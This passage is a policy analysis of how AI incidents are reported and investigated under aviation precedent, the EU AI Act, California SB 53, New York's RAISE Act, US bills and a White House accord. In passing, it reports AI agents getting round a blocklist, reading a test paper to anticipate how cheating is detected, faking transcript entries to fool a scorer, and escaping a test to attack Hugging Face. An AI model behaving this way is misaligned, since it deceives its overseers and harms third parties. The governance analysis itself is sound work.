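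Attackers could learn from the evidence too. In the PyPI run, Mythos 5 tried many email providers until it found one that PyPI had not blocked. Security researchers often withhold such details until the affected company has fixed the problem, and a developer could do the same. AI agents may also benefit from published details about how people check the agents' work. OpenAI's agents read the research paper on their test and used it to guess how the scorer would catch cheating.

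The threat of a lawsuit may discourage a developer more than any of these. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an analysis by the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler, identifies "Who knew, and when?" as the question most likely to matter after an incident. Staff messages that could show this would help an investigator understand the failure, but would also help a victim sue. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share what they find.

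### Protected reporting

Aviation makes disclosure less risky by protecting people who report mistakes. In the United States, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can write to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. NASA cannot punish them, and it removes their names before adding a report to a public database. The FAA also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and had a clean record for the previous five years. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

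An airline can avoid a fine if it reports its own violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation at once and agrees to a lasting fix. After a crash, American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages but allows the facts as evidence. AI law could similarly let victims use a developer's logs in court but not an outside reviewer's opinion about the cause. Reviewers such as METR might then get more evidence, because their conclusions would pose less legal risk to the company.

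The main objection to such protection is that it can shield wrongdoing. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. Southwest should have grounded them immediately, but an FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure and let the airline keep flying them for several days. FAA inspectors who objected took the case to Congress. In 2008 the Department of Transportation's inspector general criticised the FAA office for being too close to the airline, and Southwest later paid $7.5 million to settle.

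An incident-reporting system for AI would also need a different design, because anonymity works best in a large group. Removing a pilot's name hides one person among hundreds of thousands, but experts could probably guess which of a few leading AI developers had reported an incident. Anonymity might work better for those developers' employees. An engineer who saw a warning go unanswered could report it to a neutral body without having to trust a manager or risk breaking the company's confidentiality rules.

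Companies themselves could receive lower fines for reporting failures promptly and completely, as Arlen and Kraakman proposed for corporate crime, while victims kept their right to compensation. A developer would lose the reduction if it had acted deliberately, left out important records or let the dangerous runs continue. Someone outside the company would have to check that those runs had stopped, because the FAA supervisor failed to ensure the equivalent at Southwest.

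## What laws and bills ask of a developer after an incident

A developer that shares evidence voluntarily can stop doing so. By December 2026, the European Union and California had laws requiring developers to report certain failures to the authorities, and New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws can give officials information that a company would rather withhold. But the company usually decides whether an incident was serious enough to report, and it writes the first account of the cause.

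### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models they run on. Article 73 requires companies to report a "serious incident" involving a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. The Act's definition of a serious incident, as quoted in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, covers four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

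The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a company to report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The company can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

An American drug company must report a serious and unexpected event whether or not it thinks the drug caused it. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to it, so a company that sincerely believes something else was the cause may never report it. The European Commission's draft guidance narrows this gap by counting indirect links, such as when software misreads a scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*).

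After reporting, the company must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must also tell the authorities before its investigators alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects evidence better than anything in the American state laws, but the company does not have to wait for the authorities' permission. The rule might not have saved the message board that OpenAI wiped in July, because OpenAI was repairing a software server rather than altering a model to investigate it.

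Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, but it probably applies to very little yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission gained the power to enforce this duty a year later. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company that refuses access.

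Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice under the EU AI Act promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and to keep their incident records for at least five years. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists what they must report, including the chain of events, the available evidence and a root cause analysis. The developer writes that analysis itself, although the AI Office has the power to check it.

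### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly about transparency. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such frameworks in state and international rules. That consensus may be why investigations get so little attention.

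Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, but it can leave out logs and a root cause. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

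| Question | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable general-purpose models | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report? | Any of the four kinds of serious harm | Serious incidents, which under the code include serious cybersecurity breaches | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, or some deception of the developer by a model |
| How soon is it due? | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
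| Who investigates the cause? | The company | The company; the Commission can run its own tests | The company, if it chooses to |
| What must the company keep? | System logs for at least six months, once the postponed rules apply | Incident records for five years under the code | No specific rule for incident records |
| Who can demand more? | National authorities | The Commission | The attorney general, under general powers |
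| What becomes public? | Nothing automatically | Nothing automatically | Anonymous yearly totals, from 2027 |

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, so most of the points about California will apply there too. The main difference is a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

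### Would the Hugging Face attack have counted?

Article 73 would not have applied, because a hacking test inside a laboratory is not a high-risk use. The rules for general-purpose models are harder to apply. MLex (2026) reports a debate among lawmakers and lawyers over an exemption for research, testing and development of models not yet on the market. Most of the agents in the incident ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. The exemption does not cover testing in the real world, but nobody has settled whether a test becomes real-world testing when a model escapes from it.

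If the rules apply, someone must decide whether the harm was serious. Nobody died, and a site for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. Agents downloaded four private code repositories, which may or may not count as serious harm to property. The attack fits the code's cybersecurity breach category much better. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, so a report would have been due by 25 July.

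That deadline starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time. A reporting deadline would not have helped Anthropic discover the false murder tip sooner, even if the tip had been serious enough to qualify.

California's definition fits worse. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and SB 53 sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. METR found that some agents had faked entries in their own transcripts, which resembles this, but OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer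 and that their cheating showed no such increase in risk. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the incident qualified, and officials who never received a report would have little reason to question that judgement.

Lawmakers could define a critical safety incident more broadly. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, did not require actual harm before an event counted as one. But the draft also left out deception by the model, so it would have been narrower in that respect.

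A broad definition would also bring in more trivial cases. If OpenAI had reported every instance in which California alleges it lost control of its agents, an agency would have needed staff to decide which ones mattered. But the agency would have chosen from the full list instead of relying on the developer's selection.

### The bills in Congress

In early December 2026, three bills to regulate the most advanced AI were before the US Congress or in draft, and none has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

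In July, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, put forward the first version of the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers to report critical safety incidents to an under secretary of commerce, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports.

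The best-known part of the bill is its system of independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that these organisations would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework was adequate, and a separate auditor would certify that the company followed it. The foundation favours giving this work to private specialists because they have more expertise and capacity than the government.

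A licence would give the regulator some power over a lenient verifier. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers will have the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's pollution auditors had under the old system. Judging a framework is also a different task from finding out why a particular model attacked a server. After an incident, a verifier might conclude that the framework needs changing while relying on the developer's account of what went wrong.

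Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version still relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for model-containment language in response to the Hugging Face attack.

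The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would also use independent verifiers, but it would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This requirement could help after an incident, since a developer seeking approval for a new model has a reason to answer questions about an earlier one. It would help less with models a company keeps for its own use, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

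The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and have since released a discussion draft. "No industry gets to police itself," Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, these evaluators would not need an invitation, but they could still grow too close to the companies, as bank examiners have.

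The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people or companies. Hugging Face could then seek compensation more easily, and developers would have more reason to prevent such attacks. But unless developers also get credit for reporting what they find, greater liability could discourage them from investigating, as Arlen and Kraakman's model suggests.

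Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, but they see delay as its biggest problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has chosen a voluntary approach for now. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. They promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to test them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility that these steps will become law.

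The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have now agreed to hire their auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

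An auditor could help explain an incident if the company lets it examine why a control failed. But each company hires its own auditor, and the audit reports go to a committee of the company's board. The published commitments set no deadline for reporting an incident to the government or the public. They may still lead to better controls and records, which would help whoever investigates the next failure.

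### Employees who report concerns

Reporting laws work better if employees can tell officials about incidents that a company has not reported. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to each person who uses it.

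The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but an engineer who notices strange entries in a server log might not. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected legal violations, but it helps less when the conduct is dangerous but legal.

SB 53 also protects only disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers and colleagues with authority to investigate. It does not mention outside evaluators or journalists, so this part of the law would probably not have protected the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, however well founded their concerns were. An employee worried about the German wiki might not have been protected either, because agents trading tips on a website may not amount to a catastrophic risk.

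In the EU, the general whistleblower directive protects workers who report breaches of the AI Act. It sometimes also protects those who go public, for example if the authorities fail to act in time. But many of the people who train and test AI models work in California. The draft Great American AI Act included whistleblower provisions, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

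Even a good law mostly helps employees after they have lost their jobs. They may win compensation in court years later, but that does little for colleagues deciding now whether to speak to a reviewer.

### The case for a public investigator

Critics such as Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, argue that none of this replaces a public investigator with subpoena power. Such a body could open an inquiry without waiting for the developer to decide that an incident met a threshold. It could also set its own scope, question the on-call staff who let OpenAI's June test continue, and publish findings without the company's approval. The European Commission comes closest, since it can demand documents and test models, but it also has to enforce the whole AI Act.

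Opponents reply that a new body would be expensive, short of experts and slow. The cost may be manageable because the body would cover so few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with roughly five leading laboratories, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones. But that proposal covers routine assessment, and an investigative body would also need people who can re-run models and interpret the results. METR showed that a few skilled outsiders can learn a lot with the developer's cooperation. Delay is the more serious objection. Indonesia's investigators took a year to report on the first 737 MAX crash, and California complains that its subpoenas to OpenAI produced little. A developer would therefore still have to contain the failure and give a first account, which the public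 investigator could later correct.
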